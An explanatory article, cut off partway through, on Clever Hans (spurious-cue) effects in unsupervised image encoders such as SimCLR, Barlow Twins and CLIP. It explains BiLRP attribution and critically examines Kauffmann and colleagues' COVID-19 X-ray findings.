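# Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning: how wrong cues in a learned representation reach the classifiers built on it

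## What is a Clever Hans effect in a model trained without labels?

A Clever Hans effect is a correct output based on a cue that is irrelevant to the task. Machine learning researchers borrowed the term, which comes from the name of a horse, from psychology. They applied it to image classifiers that gave correct answers by relying on, for example, a printed tag in the corner of the picture. Those classifiers had learned from labelled examples. Much of machine learning now starts with a large model that learns from images or text without labels for the task at hand (unsupervised learning, in the broad sense), and other people then build small classifiers on top of it. Such a model may give a high similarity score to chest X-rays from two patients who have the same disease, but base that score on a line of text printed on both scans.

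Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, claim to be the first to show that faults of this kind are widespread. They worry mainly that a flaw in a shared model can pass into every classifier that depends on it, whereas a flaw in a single classifier trained on labels spoils only one task.

### From the horse to the labelled classifier

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums, calendar questions and musical puzzles with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time, and published his explanation in 1907. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and at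 most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% right in the 56 tests where he could see the questioner and 6% (two answers) in the 35 where he could not. Pfungst found that the cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

The blinders that von Osten supplied were too small. In 39 of 108 tests with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped over the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted these as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual signs. A high score therefore could not show how Hans got his answers, and neither could a test that removed the cue only some of the time.

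*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in a classifier for a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier labelled horse pictures very accurately. An attribution method, which divides a model's output among the input pixels, assigned most of the "horse" output to the lower left corner of certain images, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Removing the tag considerably weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similarly high test accuracy hardly reacted when the tag was removed, so the test scores had not shown which of the two models recognised horses.

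A Clever Hans effect is easy to define for classifiers trained with labels. In the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a task maps some features of the input to a target. A correlation between an input feature and the target is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when its decisions rest on a spurious correlation, and the survey treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for taking a shortcut.

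Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, define the effect in terms of training. A model f learns to minimise the average error between f(x) and the label y. The effect appears when f(x) amounts to g(z), where z is a part of the input that is associated with y in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Both definitions require a y. So does a looser one that *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* takes from the researcher Sturm, in which a "horse" is a system that only appears to solve a particular problem. A model trained without task labels has no particular problem of that sort, so applying the term to it takes more care than it might seem.

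### The parts of such a system

An encoder is a trained network that turns an input x into a list of numbers, called the representation of x and written Φ(x). A photograph of a goldfish, for instance, becomes a list of 2,048 numbers.

The simplest way to compare two inputs is to take the dot product of their representations, ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, which multiplies the numbers position by position and adds up the results. For (2, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 1), this gives 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. Kauffmann and colleagues use this score to measure similarity.

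A linear probe is a classifier that computes only a weighted sum of the numbers in a fixed representation. To build one that detects goldfish, a developer takes labelled photographs, leaves the encoder unchanged, and fits one weight per number so that the sum is high for goldfish and low for everything else.

An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is compared with normal examples. If the normal examples are photographs of undamaged bottles, a photograph of a chipped bottle should score higher than one of another undamaged bottle. One detector in the study, D2Neighbors, in effect scores an input x by its distance to the nearest few normal training images uⱼ. It computes this as a soft minimum over j of ‖x − uⱼ‖². An anomaly detector can show a Clever Hans effect even without an encoder, as D2Neighbors did: it works directly on pixels and relied partly on fine pixel noise.

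### How three encoders learn

Much of the evidence concerns three encoders from 2020 and 2021. The oldest is Google's SimCLR, described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). It trains on two copies of each image in a batch, each randomly altered by cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Training makes the outputs for copies of the same image more similar and the outputs for copies of different images less similar, as measured by cosine similarity (the dot product of two outputs after each is scaled to length one).

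Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) developed Barlow Twins at Facebook AI Research and New York University. It also starts from two altered copies of each image but never contrasts one image with another. It computes, over a batch, the correlation Cᵢⱼ between output i for one set of copies and output j for the other, and minimises Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ². The first term makes each output the same whatever the alteration, and the second, weighted by a constant λ, stops the outputs from duplicating one another.

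OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

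All three teams also trained linear probes on the representations to test how good they were. Zbontar and colleagues, for example, report 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels throughout. The evaluation therefore uses labels, even though the representations were learned without them.

### What makes a reason wrong when there is no task?

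One possible answer is that these encoders do have a task, the artificial one they train on. SimCLR, for example, has to match copies of the same image, so on this view a wrong reason would be one that fails to match them.

Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually have such similar colours that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell which crops belong together. They conjectured that a network could use this "shortcut", so they added random colour distortion to block it. As they increased the distortion from an eighth of its standard strength to full strength, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. With some of the weaker alterations, the network could match crops almost perfectly but still learned poor representations.

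Matching crops by colour was therefore a correct solution to the training task, and was bad only because the developers wanted features that would help to recognise objects. Someone who wanted to sort photographs by colour scheme would presumably have preferred the version without the distortion.

The X-ray example works the same way. Kauffmann and colleagues call the similarity between two scans right for the wrong reasons. It is right because both patients have COVID-19, but the reason is wrong because printed text is not a sign of the disease. They correctly point out that their method can trace the similarity back to the pixels without using the source of each scan or the labels of a downstream task. But the method only shows which pixels the similarity comes from, and a person needs a use in mind to judge those pixels irrelevant.

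The notion is still meaningful, because people publish encoders for known purposes, and an encoder for X-rays that responds mostly to printed text is a poor one for nearly all of them. But "this representation has a Clever Hans effect" is shorthand for a longer statement that specifies a task or a family of tasks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with photographs of birds. The background is spurious if the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious.

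### Encoded, dominant, used

Part of the confusion comes from treating three claims about a spurious feature as one. The feature may be *encoded*, meaning that some classifier could recover it from the representation. It may be *dominant*, meaning that it accounts for most of the similarity or distance between inputs. It may also be *used* by a particular downstream classifier, meaning that the classifier's output changes when the feature changes.

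A toy example keeps them apart. Suppose an encoder for chest X-rays produces just two numbers. The first is 3 if the scan carries a text stamp and 0 otherwise; the second is 1 if the lungs show disease and 0 otherwise. (Real encoders spread such things over hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is of the same kind.)

The representation encodes both features, but the stamp dominates. Two stamped scans of sick patients have a dot product of 9 + 1 = 10, of which the stamp contributes 9. The stamped scan of a sick patient, (3, 1), is at a squared distance of 1 from the stamped scan of a healthy patient, (3, 0), and 9 from the unstamped scan of another sick patient, (0, 1). A search for cases similar to the first patient would therefore rank the healthy patient above the other sick patient.

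A diagnostic classifier built on this representation need not use the stamp. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) ignores it and diagnoses everyone correctly. If the training data include stamped and unstamped scans of both sick and healthy patients, those are the only weights that fit. But if every sick patient in the training data has a stamp and no healthy patient has one, any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. A training procedure that favours small weights, as many do, then settles on (0.3, 0.1). With these weights, a healthy patient with a stamp gets a disease score of 0.9, and a sick patient without one gets 0.1. If the encoder had given the disease a 3 and the stamp a 1, the same procedure on the same training data would have given the healthy patient 0.1 and the sick patient 0.9. Whether the classifier relies on the stamp therefore depends both on how strongly the encoder represents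 it relative to the disease and on how stamps and disease are combined in the labelled data.

Suppose the task changes from diagnosis to reading the labels on the scans. The encoder is the same, the stamp is still encoded and dominant, and the dot product is still 10. But the stamp is now the core feature, the one that supports the task for the intended reason, and the state of the lungs is the distraction. "Encoded" and "dominant" describe the encoder for a given set of inputs and measure of distance. They apply regardless of the task, but the task determines whether they amount to a fault.

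Researchers who study language models have argued for years about whether a network uses the information its representations encode. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes the usual set-up, in which researchers freeze a trained network, such as one that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to recover a property such as the tense of the main verb from its representations. If the probe succeeds, the property is encoded. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of such work, some researchers took a successful linear probe to reveal features that the original network used. That inference has not held up well. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats being extractable as necessary for use but not sufficient. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*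 (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment that removed a property from a representation and measured how the network's behaviour changed. In that experiment, how well a probe could extract the property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some encoded information may be left over from earlier processing.

There is less evidence on the difference between information that a representation encodes and information that dominates it, but *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) gives a small example with text encoders. A trained classifier could detect whether a written account had the right qualification, but a nearest-neighbour search over the same representations could still return an account with the wrong qualification. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 64.0% on CLIP to 93.5% on the MPNet encoder, with only 48 test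 decisions for each kind of distinction.

In the language work, the probe is a measuring instrument, and the question is what the rest of the network does with the information it finds. With a general-purpose image encoder, the probe is often the product itself, such as the classifier a hospital would run, so whether it uses a feature has no answer until somebody has trained it. Similarity search and distance-based anomaly detection get their results directly from distances between representations, with no further training that could reduce the stamp's influence, so a feature that dominates the distance is already in use.

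### Shouldn't a general encoder keep such features?

Someone who builds encoders might well object that the stamp belongs in the representation. A general encoder is valuable because it can serve tasks that nobody listed in advance, and some of those tasks involve reading. Radford and colleagues count reading text in images among the abilities that CLIP learned in training, and their tests on more than thirty datasets included text recognition. Every feature is spurious for some task, so removing all such features would leave nothing in the encoder.

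Encoding a spurious feature does not seem to be a fault in itself, and Kauffmann and colleagues don't really dispute this. They found that all three encoders responded to people in photographs of fish, but they grant that detecting people may be useful for many applications. In their account, the harm arises because the encoders suppressed the features of the fish, which leaves any classifier of fish exposed to even mild spurious correlations. Similarly, the 3 for the stamp in the toy example is a problem only because it is paired with a 1.

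The suppressed fish features are probably still in the representation, but weaker than other features. Although the study describes the encoders as "unresponsive to fish features", linear classifiers on SimCLR and Barlow Twins still got more than 75% right on a fish-sorting test made up only of photographs with people in them. Backgrounds may account for some of that accuracy, but it would be odd if the shape and colour of the fish contributed nothing.

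A wrong cue can also do harm without crowding out the right one. If the toy encoder gives the stamp and the disease equal weight, 1 and 1, and every sick patient in the training data still has a stamp, the smallest classifier weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5), so half of the classifier's output still depends on the stamp. An encoder that kept all features in fair proportion would be safer to use, but a classifier trained on a badly collected set of labelled scans could still rely on a wrong cue.

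### Is CLIP unsupervised at all?

The other objection is that training on captions may not count as "unsupervised", because a caption is something a person wrote about a picture, much like a label. Radford and colleagues call their own method "natural language supervision" and list its advantages over most unsupervised and self-supervised approaches. They also note that the terminology is inconsistent. Four earlier papers on learning from images paired with text each described their method differently: as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

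CLIP counts as unsupervised only in the sense that it was trained without labels for the task at hand, such as telling one kind of truck from another or sick lungs from healthy ones. That is enough for studying what a downstream classifier inherits, since a developer who downloads CLIP is in the same position as one who downloads SimCLR. But CLIP's training was supervised by captions, which matters when tracing where a flaw came from. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's response to text to this training, because writing in an image often helps to match the image with its caption. Their main medical example, the COVID-19 case, also involves this kind of supervision, because its encoder, PubMedCLIP, is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins provide better evidence for claims about learning from images alone, although people still chose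 which alterations those networks should learn to ignore.

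## How can one tell why a model finds two images similar?

A similarity score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether an encoder finds two chest X-rays similar because of the lungs or because of a tag printed on both scans. To tell the difference, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides the score among pairs of image regions, one from each image. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues developed BiLRP in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) by extending layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains one output for one input.

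### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. It takes one output of a network, such as the score for "horse", and passes it back layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it.

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the network, which fixes the activation aⱼ of every neuron j. Neuron j contributes zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to neuron k in the layer above, where wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection between them. LRP gives the output neuron a relevance equal to the score, then divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions:

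Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ

Suppose neuron k has a relevance of 2 and receives +3 from one neuron below and −1 from another. Their proportions are 3/2 and −1/2, so they get relevances of 3 and −1, which still add up to 2. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap whose values add up to the original score. Positive values mark pixels that raised the score and negative values mark pixels that lowered it. (The sum is exact only if the network has no bias terms, the constants that a neuron adds whatever its input, because no pixel can account for those.)

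Dividing in plain proportion is only one possible rule. The LRP-γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions by multiplying them by 1 + γ. With γ = 0.5, the contributions above become 4.5 and −1, and the relevances become about 2.57 and −0.57. The total and the network are unchanged, but the heatmap is different. An LRP heatmap therefore depends partly on which rules people choose, and they often choose different ones for different layers.

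### From pixels to pairs of pixels

A heatmap of one image cannot fully explain why a model finds it similar to another, because each feature's effect on the similarity depends on the features of the other image. This is why *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) rules out integrated gradients, a popular attribution method for single inputs, as a way to explain CLIP's similarity scores. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) cites user studies in which people needed to see interactions between pairs of features to understand models that combine images and text.

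A toy encoder with two input features illustrates a pairwise explanation. "Tag" is 1 if the scan has a printed tag, "lung" measures visible disease, and the representation is Φ = (2·tag, lung). Two scans with inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.4) are represented as (2, 0.5) and (2, 0.4). Their similarity is y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ = 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2. The two tag values together contribute 4.0, or 95%, and the two lung values contribute 0.2. The tag value of one scan and the lung value of the other contribute nothing together, because no number in the representation depends on both features.

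If the encoder mixes the features, so that Φ = (2·tag + lung, lung), the similarity is 2.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 6.2. The tags contribute 4.0 and the lungs 0.4. The other 1.8 comes from multiplying the tag of one scan by the lungs of the other, which makes no medical sense. A heatmap of a single scan would include that 1.8 in its totals for the tag and the lungs, where it would go unnoticed.

For any linear encoder Φ(x) = Wx, the same division is

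y = Σᵢᵢ′ ⟨Wᵢ, Wᵢ′⟩ xᵢ x′ᵢ′,

where Wᵢ is the column of W that belongs to feature i. Real encoders are not linear, so BiLRP works backwards through the layers as LRP does, but with pairs of neurons:

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ (zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σⱼⱼ′ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′) Rₖₖ′

In the top layer, each number in one image's representation pairs only with its counterpart in the other's, and the pair's relevance is Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′). In lower layers, a pair of neurons gets relevance only if both are active and they feed a relevant pair in the layer above.

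Keeping track of every pair of neurons would be hopeless in a large network. Eberle and colleagues proved that ordinary LRP runs give the same result:

BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

This means running LRP separately on each number of the representation, for each image, and multiplying every entry of one image's heatmap by every entry of the other's. For the original toy encoder, the first number's heatmaps are (2, 0) and (2, 0), so the product for the pair of tags is 4.0. The second number's heatmaps are (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.4), so the product for the pair of lungs is 0.2.

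If an image has d input features, each heatmap has d entries and their product has d × d. A 128 × 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so two such images have about 268 million pairs of pixels. Eberle and colleagues pooled the results over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 256 blocks per image and 65,536 pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues also summed over patches of pixels, left out contributions close to zero, and drew the rest as lines between the two images. The drawing is readable, but summing can hide positive and negative contributions that cancel out within a patch.

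The number of LRP runs depends on the length of the representation. Comparing two images, each represented by 2,048 numbers, takes 4,096 runs. Eberle and colleagues cut this to 200 by adding a random projection that compresses each representation to 100 numbers, and they judged the explanations detailed enough.

### Does BiLRP pick out the right pairs?

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a large encoder's similarity scores, so Eberle and colleagues built a test case with a known one. They wrote a rule that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits and trained a small network to imitate it almost perfectly. The correct explanation is the list of matching digits, and BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods. With γ = 0, BiLRP produced some spurious negative contributions, and raising γ to 0.09 greatly reduced them. Comparing the results with the correct explanation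 showed which value of γ worked best, but no such explanation is known for an encoder of X-rays.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, ran a similar test on language. They trained a version of BERT, a text encoder, to count the nouns that two sentences share. BERT is a transformer, a network that computes how much each word should draw on every other word, and its attention and normalisation layers break the rule that relevance must add up. To restore this rule, they treated the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. BiLRP's agreement with the true noun matches was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Direct comparison of the word representations scored 0.67, and a gradient-based method without the special rules scored 0.62. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the network rather than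 in BiLRP, since the network's counts on new sentences were good but not perfect (a rank correlation of 0.89).

Vasileiou and Eberle then explained the similarity scores for all 1,379 sentence pairs in a standard test set. For a plain BERT encoder that averages its word representations, the match between the two sentences' separator markers made the strongest positive contribution. These markers have no meaning, so they're a close counterpart of the printed tag. The encoder's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with human ratings of similarity. Sentence-BERT, which its developers trained further to judge similarity, reached 0.85 and relied much less on the markers. On biomedical sentences, however, it mostly matched repeated words such as "leukemia". They point out that this works for similar sentences but is less suited to dissimilar ones, where a negation may matter.

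Perhaps the most convincing evidence for BiLRP is a prediction that a separate measurement confirmed. Eberle and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image network trained with labels, and compared pictures of faces. In the deepest layer they examined, layer 31, the similarity came from the eyes or the nose. At layer 17 it came from more of the face. They guessed that the deep layer had lost details needed to tell people apart, and tested this by training a linear classifier on each layer to identify 605 people. Accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31. Layer 17 was also more accurate on two other collections, but by a smaller margin, with 92% against 75% for another set of faces and 98% against 96% for illustrations from old astronomy books.

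### What BiLRP adds to a coloured map

An easier way to examine a representation is to draw it as a flat map with t-SNE, which shows each input as a dot and tends to place inputs with similar representations close together. Kauffmann and colleagues mapped their X-rays this way and coloured each dot by diagnosis and by the collection the scan came from. The clusters matched the collection better than the diagnosis.

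Before colouring the map by collection, somebody had to suspect that the collection mattered and have a record of it for every scan. The map then confirmed the suspicion. BiLRP needs only the two images and the encoder, so it can reveal cues that nobody thought to record. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, for example, VGG-16 gave neighbouring frames a high similarity partly because of the stationary corner flag behind the player. In a golf video, a small red object in the grass had the same effect.

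BiLRP's calculation doesn't need labels or source records, but both helped to choose what to examine in the study. The example pairs of X-rays came from the same class and the same collection. BiLRP also explains only one pair at a time, whereas the t-SNE map covers the whole dataset. It therefore makes sense to use BiLRP to find a suspicious cue and a coloured map to see how widely that cue matters.

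### Will the person looking notice the cue?

A person can easily judge a highlighted feature irrelevant only when it is visible and obviously out of place, like printed text on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training data, made sure that models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal the artefacts to a user who didn't know what to look for. Attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially when it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. The attribution methods also raised false alarms, suggesting that models relied on artefacts when they did not.

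This is the strongest evidence against the claim that attribution needs no prior hypothesis. Other researchers disputed how general it is in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that some explanations may work for unknown artefacts, though they also noted that the field has no agreed way to compare explanation methods. Both positions could be right, because an explanation can contain the information that reveals a cue even if a person looking at the picture misses it.

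Attribution maps are even harder to interpret for medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan, although people often cannot see which features reveal it. An attribution map of such an image would highlight ordinary anatomy. The paper criticises most analyses of these maps for examining images one by one and assuming that the cue is visible, and it proposes statistical comparisons across many maps instead.

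### How far can one trust the maps?

Even an observer with perfect judgement needs a map that reflects what the model does, a property called faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent ways to measure it. One is to check that the attributions add up to the model's output, but BiLRP passes this check by design, at least for networks without bias terms. In the toy example, a map that wrongly credited all 4.2 to the lungs would also pass.

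A more demanding test removes patches of the image in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the prediction should fail quickly when the highest-ranked patches go first and change little when the lowest-ranked do. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ran this test on vision transformers with images cut into 196 patches, and scored each method by the difference between the two outcomes, so higher scores are better. On ImageNet, the paper's own method scored 0.38, LRP scored 0.34, and attention rollout, the crudest of the three, which traces attention weights through the layers, scored 0.27. On two other image collections, LRP scored about 0.40 and rollout less than 0.20.

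*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reported less encouraging results from comparing attribution methods on a convolutional network and several kinds of transformer. One measure was how well the attributions predict the change in output when parts of the image are altered, and its values were close to zero almost everywhere. Some methods were also very unstable on particular networks. Grad-CAM++ had an average instability of 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on one of the transformers, although a few extreme images may account for much of such averages.

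Removal tests can also mislead, because an image with patches missing is unlike the images the model normally sees, and the model may reach the same output through different internal features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore also checks whether the output still depends on the features that produced the original prediction, and a map can fail this check even if it does well on the usual removal test.

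These tests mostly concern single predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about BiLRP. But BiLRP multiplies LRP heatmaps together, so when LRP wrongly highlights a feature in both images, the errors compound. Vasileiou and Eberle say that BiLRP's robustness depends on that of the underlying LRP runs. They also ran a perturbation test on real sentences, adding words in order of relevance, and BiLRP recovered the full sentence's representation faster than the methods they compared it with.

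The choice of rules matters more for some networks than for others. According to *HiLRP* (2026), existing rules for transformers can fail on designs that process an image at several scales. The calculation either stops at a layer it cannot handle or loses relevance without warning, which a user would miss without checking the total. *HiLRP* also cites work showing that each rule contains a hidden baseline, and that a different baseline changes which evidence gets the credit. But *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) swapped one transformer rule for another in a model of cell data and got nearly the same ranking of genes, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the test.

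Kauffmann and colleagues analysed encoders based on ResNet-50, a convolutional design, using the default settings of the Zennit software package. Eberle and colleagues had used VGG-16 and lowered γ in steps from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last. It seems unlikely that different settings would make a strong match between two text labels disappear, but it would be worth checking a fainter line in a BiLRP drawing with more than one setting before relying on it.

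A cue found with one method can be checked with another that works on a different principle. If both point to the same cue, it's much less likely to be an artefact of one method's rules. Integrated Jacobians, like BiLRP, produce a score for every pair of features, but they average over a series of interpolated inputs instead of using layer-by-layer rules, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a way to turn single-input explanations into pairwise ones for encoders like CLIP. In a test with ImageNet pictures, the pairwise versions recovered links between words and image regions that the single-input maps missed, and they took much less time than the older pairwise methods in the comparison.

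### From one pair to the whole dataset

Eberle and colleagues compared two networks on scanned astronomical tables and argue that a single pair of tables was enough to show which was better. One network, which they had designed for the task, matched the digits. The other, VGG-16, did not distinguish between different pairs of digits and based part of the similarity score on the table borders. One pair can show that a model is able to use a wrong cue, but not how often it does so, and people tend to publish the striking examples.

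Explaining many pairs takes time. Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes per sentence pair on an older graphics card. At that rate, their 1,379 pairs would take almost two days, although they could process pairs in batches and reuse results for repeated sentences. They could also summarise the results by word category, such as noun or verb, but image patches have no such categories. A technique called SpRAy sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person can inspect each cluster instead of each image. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with data in which some groups were very small. Images that break a spurious correlation often form a very small group.

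A cue can account for most of a similarity score without affecting which images the model finds most similar. Suppose every scan in a collection has the printed tag. In the original toy encoder, the pair of tags then adds exactly 4.0 to every similarity, so only the lungs affect which scans come out as most alike. BiLRP would still attribute 95% of the 4.2 to the tags, and it would be correct, because they contribute 4.0 of it. To find out why these two scans are more similar than two others, one has to explain other pairs too, including pairs that lack the suspected cue.

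### Faults with no place in the picture

A heatmap can only show which parts of an image matter to a model. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists faults that attribution can miss for this reason, including sensitivity to rescaling, to shifting the image and to its colour profile. Suppose an encoder finds two tissue images similar because the same microscope magnified them by the same amount. BiLRP would probably draw lines between cells in the two images, which would wrongly reassure a pathologist.

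Attribution also cannot highlight a missing feature. If a model finds scans from one hospital similar because they have no printed tag, there are no tag pixels to mark.

One remedy is to describe the image in terms other than pixels. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) divides a similarity among concepts that an algorithm extracts from the representation, and a concept may not correspond to one spot in the picture. A person still has to interpret each concept. For D2Neighbors, Kauffmann and colleagues divided the anomaly score among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. The pixel heatmaps had shown only a faint haze over the background, which the frequency analysis traced to fine noise.

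## Which wrong cues have been found in image representations?

Kauffmann and colleagues found image encoders that relied on printed text, or on people in the picture, when the task was about something else. In three experiments, with chest X-rays, trucks and fish, they used BiLRP to find the cue and trained a linear classifier on the representation. They compared the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on images where the cue was less helpful. All the encoders were versions of ResNet-50. The truck experiment gives the clearest evidence, because it is the only one in which they changed the cue and kept everything else the same.

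### Text on chest X-rays

The X-ray experiment imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients were available. Kauffmann and colleagues took 535 scans from a public GitHub collection with many sources; 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not. They added 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which came from a single hospital and dated from 1992 to 2015, so none of those patients had COVID-19. They split the scans by patient, so nobody appeared in both the training set and the test set.

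| | COVID-19 (GitHub) | No COVID-19 (GitHub) | No COVID-19 (NIH) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scans | 272 | 168 | 2,552 | 2,992 |
| Test scans | 70 | 25 | 45 | 140 |

A linear classifier learned to detect COVID-19 in scans from representations produced by PubMedCLIP, the version of CLIP for radiology images. Its class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans, was 88.6% on the test set but 75.2% on the GitHub scans alone. Its false positive rate, the share of negative scans it labelled as COVID-19, was 14% overall, 40% on the GitHub scans and zero on the NIH scans.

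All 70 positive test scans came from GitHub, so they count towards both accuracy figures. The whole gap between 88.6% and 75.2% therefore comes from leaving out the 45 NIH scans, which the classifier had labelled without a single mistake. The overall figures imply that it recognised 64 of the 70 positive scans and wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative scans from GitHub. (Those counts would make the GitHub accuracy 75.7% rather than 75.2%, a discrepancy too small to affect the argument.)

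BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive scans to text-like annotations that appeared on both. Annotations on the NIH scans were much more uniform than those on the GitHub scans. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the classifier inherited the encoder's reliance on text, which made it hard to tell positive from negative GitHub scans. They consider the GitHub collection more realistic than the NIH one because it is more varied, and say a false positive rate of 40% rules out any use in diagnosis.

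PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' own institute, BIFOLD in Berlin. This is plausible because PubMedCLIP was made by training CLIP further, and both encoders respond to text. But the further training, which matched radiology images with captions, could also have caused the reliance. The published experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

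### How strong is the COVID-19 evidence?

The 40% false positive rate comes from ten of 25 scans, so its 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 59%. The uncertainty is larger if several of those scans show the same patient. Even 23% would be poor for a diagnostic test. The difference between the two sources is also very unlikely to be due to chance. If the source made no difference, the probability that all ten false positives would be among the 25 GitHub scans rather than the 45 NIH scans would be about 1 in 120,000.

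A bigger problem is that a scan's source strongly predicted its label in the training set. Every positive scan came from GitHub, and 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH. A classifier that ignored the lungs and labelled every GitHub scan as COVID-19 would be right about 2,824 of the 2,992 training scans. Its class-balanced accuracy on the test set would be 82.1%, not far below the real classifier's 88.6%.

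A classifier could exploit this without relying on printed text. Scans from different hospitals may also differ in contrast, sharpness or patient position, and almost any encoder would preserve some of these differences. So the false positive rate shows that the classifier treats the two sources differently, but not that the fault began in PubMedCLIP.

Kauffmann and colleagues report results from a supervised network for trucks and fish, but not for X-rays, where it would have been a useful control. If a network trained with labels from the start made just as many false positives on the same scans, there would be little reason to blame the unsupervised encoder. There was reason to expect similar problems in supervised networks, because Kauffmann and colleagues followed the design of an earlier study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, "AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over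 signal" (2021).

A classifier that relied only on the source would have flagged all 25 negative GitHub scans. The real one got 15 of them right, so it used something more. It may have detected some actual disease or picked up differences between the many sources within the GitHub collection. These possibilities can't be told apart using this test set.

This objection doesn't affect the BiLRP result, which doesn't depend on how the collections were combined. The result is good evidence that text contributes heavily to PubMedCLIP's similarity scores, at least for the pairs Kauffmann and colleagues examined. The link between that text and the ten false positives is less certain. It could be tested by erasing the annotations, running the classifier again and counting how many of the ten it still flagged. Kauffmann and colleagues don't report such a test for the X-rays, but they did something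 similar with trucks.

### A logo on garbage trucks

ImageNet has eight classes of truck, including minivans, pickups, fire engines and garbage trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell them apart using the representations of CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For comparison, they did the same with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels.

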